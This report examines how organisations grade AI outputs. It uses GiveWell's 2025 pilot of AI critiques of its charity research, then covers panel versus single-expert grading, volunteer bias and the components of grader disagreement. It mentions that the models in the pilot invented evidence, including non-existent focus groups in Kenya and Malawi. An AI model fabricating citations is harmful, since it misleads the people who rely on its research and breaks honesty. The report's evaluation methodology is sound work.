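# Grading AI Output with Several Analysts Instead of One, and How Far Their Scores Agree

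## What happens when people grade AI output

Grading AI output means judging what an AI model has produced and giving it a score. Companies that build language models (AI systems that write text) do this to compare one version with the next. Organisations that use the models for research want to know whether the output is worth reading, which model to pay for, and whether this year's tool is better than last year's. The graders are usually people who know the subject, and they often disagree. Two competent analysts can spend the same time reading the same AI-written report and give it different scores without either having made a mistake.

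In this report, an item is one AI output to be graded, such as a report, an answer or a single critique. A grader is any person or model that scores an item, and an analyst is a human grader on the team that would use the output. A rubric is a set of written criteria for which score an item earns, and can be anywhere from one line to several pages long. Without a rubric, graders use their own standards, which they may never have put into words.

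Most grading takes one of four forms. Suppose the item is an AI critique of a research report.

- *Yes or no.* The grader decides whether the critique is worth pursuing. The share of yeses is easy to report and easy to grasp, but a near miss counts the same as nonsense.
- *A numerical scale*, say from 1 to 5. This keeps the near misses apart from the nonsense. It also brings in a new source of disagreement, because one person's 3 may be another's 4.
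- *A checklist.* The grader answers narrow questions (does the critique cite a source? does the report already deal with the point?) and adds up the ticks. Graders have less room to differ, and more now depends on whoever chose the questions.
- *A choice between two outputs.* The grader says which of two critiques is better and never has to decide what a 4 means. The winner may still be useless.

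The form also determines which statistics can describe how well graders agree.

### Correctness, quality and usefulness

Graders can agree on the grading form and still be answering different questions. GiveWell, for example, is a nonprofit that researches charitable programmes and directs donations to the ones it finds most cost-effective. In 2025 it had AI models criticise its own research (*What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research*, 2025). One critique concerned programmes that chlorinate drinking water. In water with a lot of organic matter, repeated chlorine dosing can create by-products called trihalomethanes, which may carry health risks that offset some of the benefit.

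The chemistry is right, and the World Health Organization's drinking-water guidelines describe it. So the critique does well on correctness, which is whether the claims are true and the reasoning holds. Quality is whether the critique is clear, complete and well sourced, and emphasizes the right points. A correct critique can still be poorly made, for instance if readers have to search for the evidence themselves. Usefulness is how much the critique helps particular people with their work, so it depends on the reader. GiveWell's water team already had by-products on its list of things to investigate, but a new colleague, or another funder starting on water, might have learned something important from the same critique.

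GiveWell counted the by-products critique among the worthwhile ones anyway. Its staff had not included the issue in the material they gave the model, so the model had found a real problem unaided, and that gave them some confidence in what it might find in areas they knew less well. One forum reader objected that the model might have seen GiveWell's own remarks on such issues in its training data. Brendan Phillips of GiveWell replied that the critiques in question did not appear in its public writing on those topics either, which answers the objection fairly well. But counting this critique means that "useful" in the pilot covered both advice on the programme and evidence about the model. A grader who cared only about the advice could reasonably have rejected it.

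### GiveWell's 2025 pilot

GiveWell challenges its own research to find where it could be wrong, which it calls red teaming. Its staff had done this by hand for some programmes, in one case over several weeks, but lacked the capacity to do it for everything they fund. From May to September 2025 they tried using AI models instead.

At first, the staff simply gave a model a published report and asked for critiques. Many of the critiques were exaggerated, repeated concerns that the report already discussed, or raised academic points with no bearing on the cost-effectiveness estimate. The staff developed a longer procedure by trial and error.

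1. ChatGPT 5 Pro, in a mode that searches for and summarises literature, wrote a 15-to-20-page overview of the academic work on the topic.
2. Staff gave a model this overview together with GiveWell's own report and internal documents, such as grant approvals or transcripts of calls with experts. The prompt told the model to draft 20 to 30 critiques without filtering, check whether the report already covered each one, estimate how far each could change the cost-effectiveness figure, and keep the top 15.
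3. Researchers on the relevant grantmaking teams read the critiques and picked out those that seemed most important and worth investigating.

The whole process took about 75 minutes of staff time per area, including about an hour for the review. For a list of 15 critiques, the review time comes to about four minutes each, which is probably enough to recognise a familiar worry or a misreading of one's own model, but too little to look up whether an unfamiliar worry has any basis.

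People had to do the third step at the time, because AI was no help in filtering its own critiques, as GiveWell reported in a forum post about the pilot. The models also invented evidence. One of the water critiques was that free chlorine dispensers might weaken local officials' incentive to build piped water systems, and it cited focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that do not exist. The water team kept the critique because the worry was plausible without them, but a grader scoring for correctness would have had good reason to reject it.

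The procedure covered six grantmaking areas. The counts below come from GiveWell's account of each. "New" means the staff had not previously considered the issue.

| Area | Who reviewed | Critiques | Picked | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water chlorination | Water team | about 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Treatment of acute malnutrition | Nutrition team | about 25 | 2 | 1 |
| Syphilis screening and treatment | One researcher | about 15 | 3 | 2 |
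| Malaria vaccines | One researcher | about 15 | 2 | 1 |
| Preventive malaria drugs for children | Malaria and red-teaming teams | three runs, no total given | 3 | 0 |
| Insecticide-treated bed nets | Malaria team | about 15 | 3 | 1 |

GiveWell reports that about 15% of the critiques were useful. The rest seemed unlikely to affect its conclusions or misunderstood its work. The table shows a similar share for the five areas with a clear count, where reviewers picked 14 of roughly 85 critiques (16%). Only six of those 14 were new, which lowers the share to 7%. Which figure to emphasise depends on what the organisation wanted from the exercise.

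The standard for picking a critique also varied. A common reason for rejecting one was that it seemed unlikely to change the bottom line. Yet the water team kept its four picks because they merited a look, though it did not expect any of them to have a major impact on its assessment. The syphilis researcher expected a critique about substandard or falsified medicines to have a modest effect, but kept it because GiveWell had spent little time on the question considering how much money it had put into syphilis programmes. These decisions are sensible, but a busier colleague might have made them differently.

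People picked between two and four entries as the most important in each of the six lists, and only two in the longest. They may have stopped at about three whatever the list contained, though six lists are too few to tell. If they did, a prompt that kept 30 critiques instead of 15 would have roughly halved the percentage picked with no change in the model.

A single researcher picked the critiques for syphilis and for malaria vaccines, and one or more teams picked them for the other four areas. The two kinds of reviewer picked at about the same rate: 5 critiques out of 30 for the single researchers, and 9 out of 55 for the three teams with clear counts. This is weak evidence that they applied the same standard, because no list went to two separate sets of reviewers. Reviewers picked 27% of the critiques on water and 8% of those on malnutrition. The models may have produced better critiques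 on water, the materials on water may have left more out, or the nutrition team may be harder to please. The published counts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. They also show little about agreement within a team, since GiveWell reports one joint result per area and no individual scores.

GiveWell attributes the differences between areas to how fully its staff had already reviewed the academic literature. It found the models more helpful on syphilis, where that review was incomplete, than on bed nets, which the staff had studied thoroughly. This may well be right, since the literature search turned up syphilis studies that the staff had not seen. That is better evidence than the percentages, which give the explanation little support. Syphilis and bed nets each had three picks out of about 15, of which two were new for syphilis and one for bed nets. The whole gap is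 therefore one critique, and one reviewer might have heard of a critique that is new to another.

### After the pilot

By December 2025, GiveWell's impression was that the share of useful critiques had risen to around 30%. In the forum post, GiveWell called this a "rough guess" and noted that it had not systematically retested with the same prompts and materials. It credited the improvement to fewer invented details, a better grasp of its research context, and critiques closer to the type its staff were looking for. Some of the improvement surely came from the models. But after months of reading AI critiques, researchers may also have begun to write better follow-up questions, see the point of a half-formed critique sooner, or accept weaker critiques without noticing. An informal impression cannot separate a better model from a more practised or more lenient grader. GiveWell did not consider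 30% enough to change how it works.

The models themselves are old by now. GiveWell tested ChatGPT 5 Pro from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and all three companies have since released much stronger ones. So neither 15% nor 30% is a fair estimate of what a current model would achieve on the same task. (GiveWell felt that ChatGPT 5 Pro gave the most consistently useful critiques of the three, but it published no separate percentages for them, so this too rests on the reviewers' impression.)

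An outside developer soon tried to improve on GiveWell's rate of 15 to 30%. *GiveWell's AI red-teaming limitations aren't a model problem*, a 2026 forum post, describes a chain of AI agents in which some propose critiques, one checks the facts and citations, and others challenge the remaining critiques. On GiveWell's public water research, the chain produced 31 critiques, of which 28 survived. The post compares this "signal rate" of about 90% with GiveWell's figure.

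The two numbers measure different things. In the pilot, people who work on the programme decided which critiques were worth their time, while in the chain, AI agents decided which were accurate and defensible. A critique could therefore pass every stage of the chain even if it told the water team something it had known for years. The developer concedes that such a high pass rate may mean the filters were too permissive, but the system may also be better. To find out, GiveWell's water team would have to grade both sets of critiques without knowing which was which.

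Phillips replied to the post that GiveWell had since built a multi-agent system that performed better than the method in the original write-up, though he gave no figure. Most of its agents take on different red-teaming "personas", and a few handle quality control. He had earlier expected that a first pass by AI would be worthwhile in almost all cases by the end of 2026. GiveWell's more recent public account is less positive. In the notes to *Pressure-Testing Our Research as GiveWell Grows*, a podcast episode from August 2026, GiveWell reported that an AI tool, with human oversight, now catches errors in its cost-effectiveness models that previously took tedious staff review, but that using AI to critique its research had met with "more limited success". Part of the reason may be that critiques are harder to grade. Anyone can confirm a wrong spreadsheet formula by checking the cell, but someone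 has to decide whether a possible weakness in a malaria programme deserves a week of work.

A figure like 15% doesn't show who graded the critiques. For syphilis it was one researcher, so it is unclear whether the result reflects the critiques, that researcher's judgment, or what GiveWell as a whole would find helpful. A colleague who spent a separate hour on the same list might have picked a different three. If so, it is also unclear how many people would have to read the list before the percentage stopped depending on who they were. Each extra reader would need about an hour per area, so a second opinion on all six areas would have taken less than one working day.

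## Useful to whom: one reviewer as a sample of a team

The closer a score is to the result of having every member of a team grade the item, the better it represents the team. If six of a team's eight analysts would call a report useful, a score of 75% represents the team well, but one analyst's "not useful" does not, even if that analyst had good reasons. A representative score can still be wrong, because the whole team may believe an invented citation and approve the report.

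The case for asking several analysts comes down to a short argument:

1. How useful an item is depends on what the reader already knows and what they are working on.
2. The members of a team differ in both.
3. The organisation wants to know what the item is worth to the team.

So one member's score is a sample of one, and weak evidence about everybody else.

### How well the premises hold

Usefulness depends on the reader. Aaron Tay, in *Better AI Search Rubrics*, gives examples from university libraries. A librarian supporting a systematic review needs to know exactly what a search tool looked for and be able to repeat the search. An undergraduate writing an essay mostly wants a few credible sources quickly, so the same tool could deserve a low mark from the librarian and a high one from the student. Anthropic, in a January 2026 guide to testing AI agents, applies this to research reports,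 where a market scan, due diligence for an acquisition and a scientific report each need a different standard of "comprehensive" or "well-sourced". These differences can also change decisions. *Predicting Relevance based on Assessor Disagreement* (2015) cites earlier work in which graders' familiarity with the task and subject significantly affected comparisons between search engines.

It is less certain how much the members of one team differ. Balepur, Hamada and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Don't Know What You Want*, had 21 computer science researchers try a tool that writes literature reports tailored to the reader. Each brought five papers and three questions of their own. Frequent coders asked for code snippets and theorists for formulas, and some wanted whole sections highlighted while others wanted only the key numbers. But these were freelancers with separate projects, and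 colleagues usually have more in common. If eight analysts have the same training and do the same job, one of them may be nearly as good as all eight. GiveWell's teams, by contrast, cover subjects as different as syphilis and bed nets, so one team's needs are a poor guide to another's.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the organisation wants to know the value to the team. Sometimes it only wants to know whether a claim is true, regardless of what the team needs. "Value to the team" can mean the share of members who benefit, the total time they save, or whether anyone benefits at all. The share matters for a tool that people use separately. But if a critique is of a shared cost-effectiveness model, one analyst who sees the point can correct the model for everyone, even if seven others rate the critique "not useful".

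Calling the score a sample also implies that the organisation chose the reviewer at random, and that the reviewer reported only how useful the output was to them. Organisations rarely choose reviewers this way, and a reviewer who knows the team well may be able to answer for others.

### Eight analysts and a tool that three of them need

Take a team of eight that is considering an AI tool for literature searches. Three of the analysts would find it useful and five would not, so the true share is 37.5%. The organisation doesn't know this and asks either one analyst or a panel, meaning several graders who score the same items independently. If it draws the names at random and goes with the majority, these are the chances that the verdict is "useful":

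| Who grades | Chance of the verdict "useful" |
|---|---|
| One analyst | 37.5% |
| Three analysts, majority vote | 28.6% |
| Five analysts, majority vote | 17.9% |
| All eight, majority vote | 0% |

There are 56 ways to choose three people out of eight. Fifteen of these panels contain exactly two of the three analysts who need the tool and one contains all three, so those analysts form a majority in 16 of the 56 panels, or 28.6%. There are also 56 possible panels of five. A majority there takes three yeses, so the panel has to include all three of those analysts, which happens in 10 of the 56.

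The falling percentages are good news if the organisation wants to know what most people think. Most of the team would not benefit, so "not useful" is the right answer, and larger panels reach it more reliably. But if the organisation is deciding whether to buy three licences, larger panels are more likely to mislead it, because the majority verdict hides the minority who would benefit. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* describes the same loss of information in labels for toxic comments, where two comments can get the same winning label even though graders were much more evenly split on one.

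The remedy is to report how many reviewers said yes. A random panel of three contains exactly one yes 54% of the time, and the organisation then reads "one in three", which is close to the true share of 37.5%. A random panel of five contains exactly two yeses equally often, for a reported share of 40%. One reviewer who answers yes or no can only produce 0% or 100%, both far from the true share.

That last limit comes partly from the question. A reviewer could instead estimate how many of the eight would use the tool, and "about three" would be an excellent answer. The result would then depend on how well the reviewer knows the other seven rather than on sampling luck.

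### Volunteers and enthusiasts

The percentages above assume that reviewers are chosen at random. In practice, AI output is often graded by people who have time or like trying new tools. GiveWell, for instance, chose the areas for its pilot partly by which teams were interested and had time to take part.

Recruiting more volunteers does not correct this bias. In a department of 80 where 30 people would find a tool useful, the true share is again 37.5%. If those 30 are twice as likely to volunteer as the other 50, about 55% of the volunteers will call the tool useful. That expected figure is the same for a panel of ten as for a panel of forty, but the larger panel makes it look more reliable.

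Selection can also lower the result. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly decided whether software developers could use AI on each task in an experiment. More and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The experiment therefore lost many of the people and tasks that AI was likely to help most. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among developers returning from an earlier study, against 4% less among new recruits. Both estimates are compatible with no effect, and the gap between them may be chance. METR concluded that its data were only very weak evidence about the size of the benefit.

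Enthusiasts may also be worse at spotting errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked labels an AI had suggested. Those with a more negative attitude to AI changed more labels, sometimes wrongly, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer of the AI's mistakes. (More than half of the participants skipped the survey about attitudes, so this comparison has a selection problem of its own.) A panel of people who like AI could therefore overrate both the usefulness and the correctness of the output.

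The effect of enthusiasm is not always large. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) surveyed students and instructors at a liberal arts college, then repeated the analysis with AI users only. The share who saw AI as helping with coding, rather than doing it for the student, was 62.4% in the full sample and 64.2% among users. But the survey counted anyone who had used AI even rarely as a user, so the comparison is a weak test of enthusiasm's effect.

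Filling a panel with outsiders is not safe either. In *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (2025), 7 in-house and 24 outside annotators rated the features of a tool for writing conversations based on retrieved documents. The groups' average ratings differed by only 0.04 points for the option to edit the model's text, but by 1.41 points for the value of the tool's pop-up hints. An organisation could not have known in advance which features the outsiders would rate the same way as its own staff.

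With a team of eight, the easiest option is to ask everyone. A larger organisation can draw names at random within each type of work and record who declined and why.

### The case for a single expert

Hamel Husain, a consultant who has helped more than 30 companies set up tests of their AI products, recommends the opposite. *Q: How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), one of a set of answers on his website, advises most small and medium-sized companies to appoint one domain expert as a "benevolent dictator" on quality. This might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses legal documents. The expert can take input from colleagues but makes the final decisions.

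The most practical reason to use one grader is that several graders produce conflicts, and work on the product stops while they resolve them. Husain, in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, adds that a single expert keeps the standard consistent. If the same person grades every version of a product, a change in the score is more likely to reflect a change in the product, as long as that person's standard does not drift. Willison (2024), a software developer with a widely read blog, passed on the advice to use one expert rather than many because it keeps the scores consistent.

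Experts also know things they have never written down. Husain has them give each output a pass or a fail and explain why, and finds that this brings out expectations they could not have listed beforehand. Outside annotators lack this knowledge, and according to *Q: Should I outsource annotation & labeling to a third party?*, also on Husain's website, they can create more disagreement than they resolve. Finally, experts who helped to shape a product feel responsible for it and are more likely to approve it. (That is convenient for the developers, though it's also a reason to get a second opinion.)

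Husain expects team members to disagree about what is acceptable, but denies that the company needs to measure the disagreement. Since it can't please everyone, he concludes, it should satisfy the right person. If a team thinks it needs five experts to judge one interaction, he suspects that the product is trying to do too much. He makes an exception for large organisations and those that work across several domains or cultures, though even there he thinks one expert is often enough. If a company has to rely on its leaders as the experts, he says they should regularly check their assumptions against feedback from real users. This is a significant concession, because it means that the person who sets the standard can be wrong about the people it is for.

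Other practitioners prefer several graders. Google's *Build an expert judge*, a guide for web developers who want an AI model to grade outputs, says one expert is enough to start with but warns that the model will inherit that person's biases. Two experts can reveal a disagreement, and the guide calls three or more the "gold standard". Anthropic says two experts would independently reach the same verdict on a good test task, and suggests human studies with several raters for subjective output.

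Google's method and Husain's both produce a single standard. Google's experts discuss their disagreements, rewrite the rubric until they mostly agree, and then reduce their votes to one majority label per item, which makes the standard depend less on one person's quirks. Neither method is designed to find out how many colleagues would benefit from an output. Both are also advice from practice, not results from an experiment that compared one expert with several.

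### Three cases

A single expert is the better choice when a product has one defined standard. Husain worked with the software company Honeycomb on an assistant that turns plain-English requests into database queries. One employee, Phillip, judged whether the queries were good, and his explanations became examples for an AI grader. If a user asks for records from a certain internet address, the query either filters for that address or it doesn't, so a panel would mostly have repeated what Phillip said. Experts seem to agree more when there is something to verify. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), they agreed more often about which of two AI reports was better when the subject was law or science than when it was the arts or daily life. But Honeycomb's standard also covered which query would be most useful for analysis, and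 other users might have disagreed with Phillip about that.

*A team with varied tasks.* A research organisation that funds bed nets, vaccines and water treatment can't follow the advice to narrow its scope, because its job is to cover all of them. It can appoint one expert for each area, as GiveWell in effect did for syphilis and malaria vaccines. This works for a critique of a single programme, but not for choosing one AI model for everybody, since the syphilis expert has no special insight into what the water team needs. The sampling argument is strongest here, and the panel should include people from each area.

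Sometimes only one specialist on a team can check an output. One AI critique in GiveWell's pilot was about measuring the effect of malnutrition treatment. Programmes weigh children at admission, when they tend to be at their worst, so some of the later weight gain would have happened without treatment. An analyst with no training in statistics can't judge whether this is a serious problem, and asking five such analysts doesn't help.

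Sometimes, though, graders lack only reference material. In *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated images matched things such as a named landmark or artistic style. They answered "unsure" 63% of the time, but only 2.5% of the time when they could see reference pictures next to the image. Comparing two pictures is much easier than assessing a statistical argument, so a short briefing would probably help less with the malnutrition critique. It makes sense for the specialist to decide whether the critique is right, and for colleagues to say whether it would change anything in their work.

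### Setting a standard and predicting what colleagues need

There are good reasons for one named person to decide what an organisation accepts. A head of research can require, without a vote, that every AI report cite primary sources. But whether a particular tool would save the junior analysts time is a question of fact, and the head of research can be wrong about it. Much of the dispute over single experts comes from assuming that whoever has the authority to set the standard can also predict who will benefit.

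It is difficult to predict whether someone else will find an output useful. Balepur and colleagues gave four AI models the papers their participants had chosen, along with examples of outputs that users had liked and disliked. The models predicted satisfaction no better than always guessing the more common answer. These were 2025 models judging strangers, and a manager who has worked with someone for years knows much more about that person. But people also struggle to predict their own benefit. Balepur and colleagues point out that a participant who calls a tool a great timesaver in a 90-minute interview is making a forecast, and METR found developers' estimates of their speedup unreliable. So even a vote by all eight analysts measures how useful they expect the output to be, unless they have already used it in real work.

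Handing a standard over to other people is also hard. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) used workshops to turn community members' views into written criteria. When individual annotators applied the criteria, their own interpretations still affected the labels. The criteria also left out some of the visual details that community members relied on. This supports Husain's point about unwritten knowledge, so whoever sets the standard should grade at least some of the items personally.

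An organisation can test how well its expert predicts the analysts' judgements. The expert writes down how many of the eight analysts would find each of ten items useful, and then the analysts grade the same items. If the predictions are close to the actual counts, the expert can keep grading items of that type alone until the team or the tool changes. If the expert keeps predicting seven when only three analysts find an item useful, the organisation needs the panel, regardless of who makes the final decision.

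### When some votes should count for more

Giving each analyst an equal vote measures how many people would benefit, but a buyer may care more about how much of the work would benefit. Suppose the team of eight writes 40 literature reviews a year, and the three analysts who would find the search tool useful write 30 of them. The tool would then be useful to 37.5% of the team but for 75% of the reviews. Weighting each analyst's vote by the number of reviews they write makes sense here because the tool is for one known task.

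The weakness of weighting votes by past use is that past use depends on the tools analysts had. Some developers in METR's experiment said they attempted different types of tasks once they had AI agents. An analyst who never writes literature reviews because each one takes two weeks might write several with a good search tool, but would have no weight in the vote on whether to buy it.

Giving experts' scores more weight suits questions they are more likely to get right, such as whether a claim is true or new to the field. It can backfire when scoring usefulness, because the person who knows the most about a subject often has the least to learn from a report on it. If a report is for general staff, counting the specialist's score twice makes the result less representative of its readers. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) recommends near-experts, who know the field but not the exact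 topic, when the aim is to reflect the judgment of general users, although this rests on a study with only five annotators.

A reviewer who finds a factual error should get a veto, not just a larger vote. Tay proposes "gates", requirements that a tool must meet before any other score counts. If the specialist finds that a report's central evidence doesn't exist, seven colleagues who liked the report shouldn't be able to outvote them.

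Whoever chooses the weights also gains power over the result. Tay warns that librarians who design a scoring system may heavily weight usage statistics and vendor support, which matter to librarians but not to a reader looking for a paper. It is safer to fix the weights before anyone has seen the scores, and to report the unweighted vote count next to the weighted result.

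## What makes a score subjective

Two analysts read the same AI-written memo about a vaccine programme, and one gives it 8 out of 10 while the other gives it 5. Such a gap can have at least six causes, which people tend to group together by saying that usefulness is subjective. An organisation should respond to these causes differently. For example, if one analyst overlooked a serious error in the memo, that analyst's score needs correcting, but if the two do different work, both scores may be right.

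### Six reasons for the gap

The gap may come from a slip or a missed fact, which makes a score wrong by the grader's own standard. For example, the analyst who gave 8 may not have noticed that the memo's main study was of adults, although the programme vaccinates infants. Once a colleague points this out, the analyst agrees that 8 was a mistake.

The analyst who gave 5 may instead be a hard marker. Severity is a grader's tendency to score everything lower or higher than other graders do. Two graders can differ in severity and still rank ten memos in the same order. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI responses about mental health on a five-point scale, and their overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64.

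An item-specific difference is the part of the gap between two analysts' scores on one item that remains after accounting for how harshly each analyst scores in general. Perhaps the first analyst is working on vaccine prices this month and the second is not. On a memo about bed nets, their scores could be the other way round. The argument for a panel relies on these differences.

Graders also disagree with themselves. A memo that earns an 8 on Monday may earn a 6 on Friday, when the grader is tired or has just read a much better one. The size of the change varies considerably. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale and rated some of the pairs again much later, in reverse order. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. In *Developing Consistency Among Undergraduate Graders Scoring Open-Ended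 Statistics Tasks* (2024), an instructor and several undergraduates scored the same student answers twice, about ten weeks apart. The agreement between the instructor's two sets of scores was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the least consistent undergraduate, the confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 0.68.

A grader can also be consistent on one part of a task and inconsistent on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment does in the story. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The differences weren't random, since the labels followed much the same sequence but began a step earlier or later.

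Analysts may also read the rubric differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper on the human ratings that companies use to train language models, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one person, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. The mental-health experts seem to have read the criterion for boundaries and ethical disclaimers differently. One expert gave 170 responses a 4 on it, and another gave 163 of those responses a 2. Carelessness would not produce such a regular pattern. A difference in overall strictness doesn't explain it either, because these two experts were 0.55 points apart on average across all the criteria but 1.69 points apart on this one.

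Finally, the question may have more than one reasonable answer. An analyst who has to say yes or no to whether the memo is useful may think it a good introduction but a poor basis for a decision, and could honestly give either answer. This differs from a disagreement about the rubric, where each grader has one firm answer to their own version of the question. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes. A task is ambiguous if the instructions leave out context the grader needs, such as who the memo is for, and vague if a concept in the instructions, such as "useful", has no clear definition.

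### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Three of these differences have well-known names from *Noise* (2021), a book by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. *How noisy is your company*, a review of the book in strategy+business, gives an example of each. *Level noise* is variation in people's average judgements, as when some judges give longer sentences for bank robbery than others. *Pattern noise* is variation in how people respond to particular cases, as when an insurance underwriter prices one policy differently from colleagues. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's judgements, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

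Level noise corresponds to severity, pattern noise to item-specific differences, and occasion noise to a grader's day-to-day inconsistency. The scheme has no separate names for slips, different readings of the rubric or open questions, because it sorts differences by how they appear in the scores rather than by their cause.

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein tentatively suggest that pattern noise is usually larger than level noise and that occasion noise is usually small. A large study of expert ratings is consistent with the first claim. In *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026) analysed 239,521 ratings from H1 Connect, where invited specialists rate published biomedical papers as good, very good or exceptional. In their simplest model, the rater's severity accounted for 26% of the variation in ratings and the paper for 18%.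 When they also let raters give different weights to attributes such as novelty, severity accounted for 11.5% of the variation, the differing weights for 49.5%, and papers and journals together for 7%.

I would not take the 49.5% at face value, and the paper itself gives reasons for caution.

The specialists chose the attribute tags themselves, so some of the apparent difference in weighting may come from different ideas of what a tag means. The full model also explains only 42% of the variation by a standard measure, which is hard to reconcile with 61% from the judges alone. The direction of the result is more secure, because the share for differing weights fell to 0.6% when Ward and colleagues shuffled the attributes at random, so the weights do reflect something real. The share for papers is small partly because specialists on the platform recommend work they already think is good, which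 leaves less difference in quality to detect.

How strictly someone grades can also depend on what they are grading. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), reviewers scored recordings of interviews by an AI agent. The fortnight in which an interview was recorded explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and the fortnight and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%. But a reviewer could be stricter than colleagues on the graded questions and more lenient about flagging a deal-breaker, so no single correction for strictness would have worked.

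### A model of a score

A simple equation keeps these components apart:

score = overall mean + item effect + grader effect + item-specific difference + remainder

The item effect is how far an item's average score lies above or below the overall mean. The grader effect is how far a grader's average score lies above or below that mean, and it measures the grader's severity. The item-specific difference is how much a grader consistently differs from the others on one item. The remainder is the part of the score that would change if the same person graded the item again.

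Suppose analysts A and B each score two outputs out of 10.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Analyst's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst A | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Analyst B | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Output's average | 6.5 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

The overall mean is 5.5. Output 1 averages 6.5 and output 2 averages 4.5, so the item effects are +1 and −1. Analyst A averages 6 and analyst B averages 5, so the grader effects are +0.5 and −0.5. Those effects predict that A will give output 1 a score of 5.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 7. A gave it 8, which leaves +1 unexplained. The same subtraction works for all four scores:

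| Score | Mean | Item effect | Grader effect | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on output 1: 8 | 5.5 | +1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| A on output 2: 4 | 5.5 | −1 | +0.5 | −1 |
| B on output 1: 5 | 5.5 | +1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| B on output 2: 5 | 5.5 | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |

If the remainder is zero, the last column contains the item-specific differences, which matter more here than severity. A is more lenient than B by 1 point on average, scoring 3 points higher on output 1 and 1 point lower on output 2. After a correction for severity, A is 2 points above B on output 1 and 2 points below on output 2. The analysts still disagree about whether output 1 is better, because A scores it 4 points above output 2 and B scores the two equally.

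With only two graders, the model's item-specific differences are always equal and opposite, so they can't be used to tell whether A or B is the unusual grader. The effects are also relative to the people who graded. If both analysts are lenient, or both miss the same invented citation, the error becomes part of the overall mean or the item effect and doesn't show up as disagreement.

### Separating a lasting difference from a passing one

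Each score leaves one number in the last column, which in the model is the sum of an item-specific difference and a remainder. A's +1 on output 1 could be all item-specific difference, all remainder, or a combination such as +3 and −2. Scoring more items doesn't separate the two terms, because each new score adds one number but two unknowns.

A second score from the same grader helps distinguish a lasting difference in taste from a temporary one. Suppose A and B grade both outputs again a month later without seeing their first scores. If A gives 8 and 4 again and B gives 5 and 5, the differences look lasting. If A instead gives 6 and 6 and B gives 7 and 3, A's scores average 7 and 5 over the two rounds and B's average 6 and 4. These averages are exactly what the item and grader effects predict, so the apparent difference in taste would have been temporary.

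Real results will fall between these extremes, and two outputs are too few to judge by. With more outputs, the organisation can estimate the variance of the remainder by squaring the difference between a grader's two scores for each output, averaging the squares and halving the result. If five scores move by 0, 1, 0, 2 and 1 points, the squares average 1.2, so the variance is about 0.6. This assumes that the grader did not become generally stricter or more lenient between the two rounds.

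*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that regrading is appealing because both labels come from one person, so differences between people can't be why the labels diverge. Its main weakness is that an analyst who remembers giving a memo 8 will probably give it 8 again, which makes the grading look steadier than it is. Regrading also misses some problems. Ghafouri and colleagues note that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be perfectly consistent while answering a different question from everyone else.

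So the organisation needs other checks as well, and the causes do not line up neatly with the terms of the model:

| Reason for the gap | Where it appears in the model | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Slip or missed fact | Remainder, or item-specific difference if the grader would miss it again | Check the facts and show the grader |
| Severity | Grader effect | Compare averages over the same items |
| Different needs or knowledge | Item-specific difference | Regrade blind, then ask for reasons |
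| Inconsistency from day to day | Remainder | Regrade blind |
| Different reading of the rubric | Grader effect if it shifts every item equally, otherwise item-specific difference | Ask for reasons |
| Several reasonable answers | Remainder or item-specific difference | Reword the question, or ask which other answers the grader would accept |

Asking analysts for their reasons is probably the most useful step for the effort involved. "I gave it 5 because I can't act on it" and "I gave it 5 because the main study was of adults" explain the same score but have different consequences, and either takes only a minute to write. Organisations often lose this information. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) observes that in most annotation projects nobody records which guideline an annotator applied to which item. People can also invent reasons after the fact, so a stated reason needs checking.

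Rewording a question tests whether an analyst's opinion depends on the phrasing. An analyst might first answer "Would this memo help you?" and later "Would you lose anything if you had never seen this memo?" If the answers conflict, the wording probably produced at least one of them.

Inconsistent raters can change an overall result. Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts were. The majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts, and average ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency doesn't explain the whole 18.6%. The shift in the averages is harder to attribute to chance and suggests that the inconsistent raters leaned in one direction.

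### Error or information

Suppose the checks find no slip, and the two analysts stand by their 8 and 5. Researchers disagree about what the remaining gap means.

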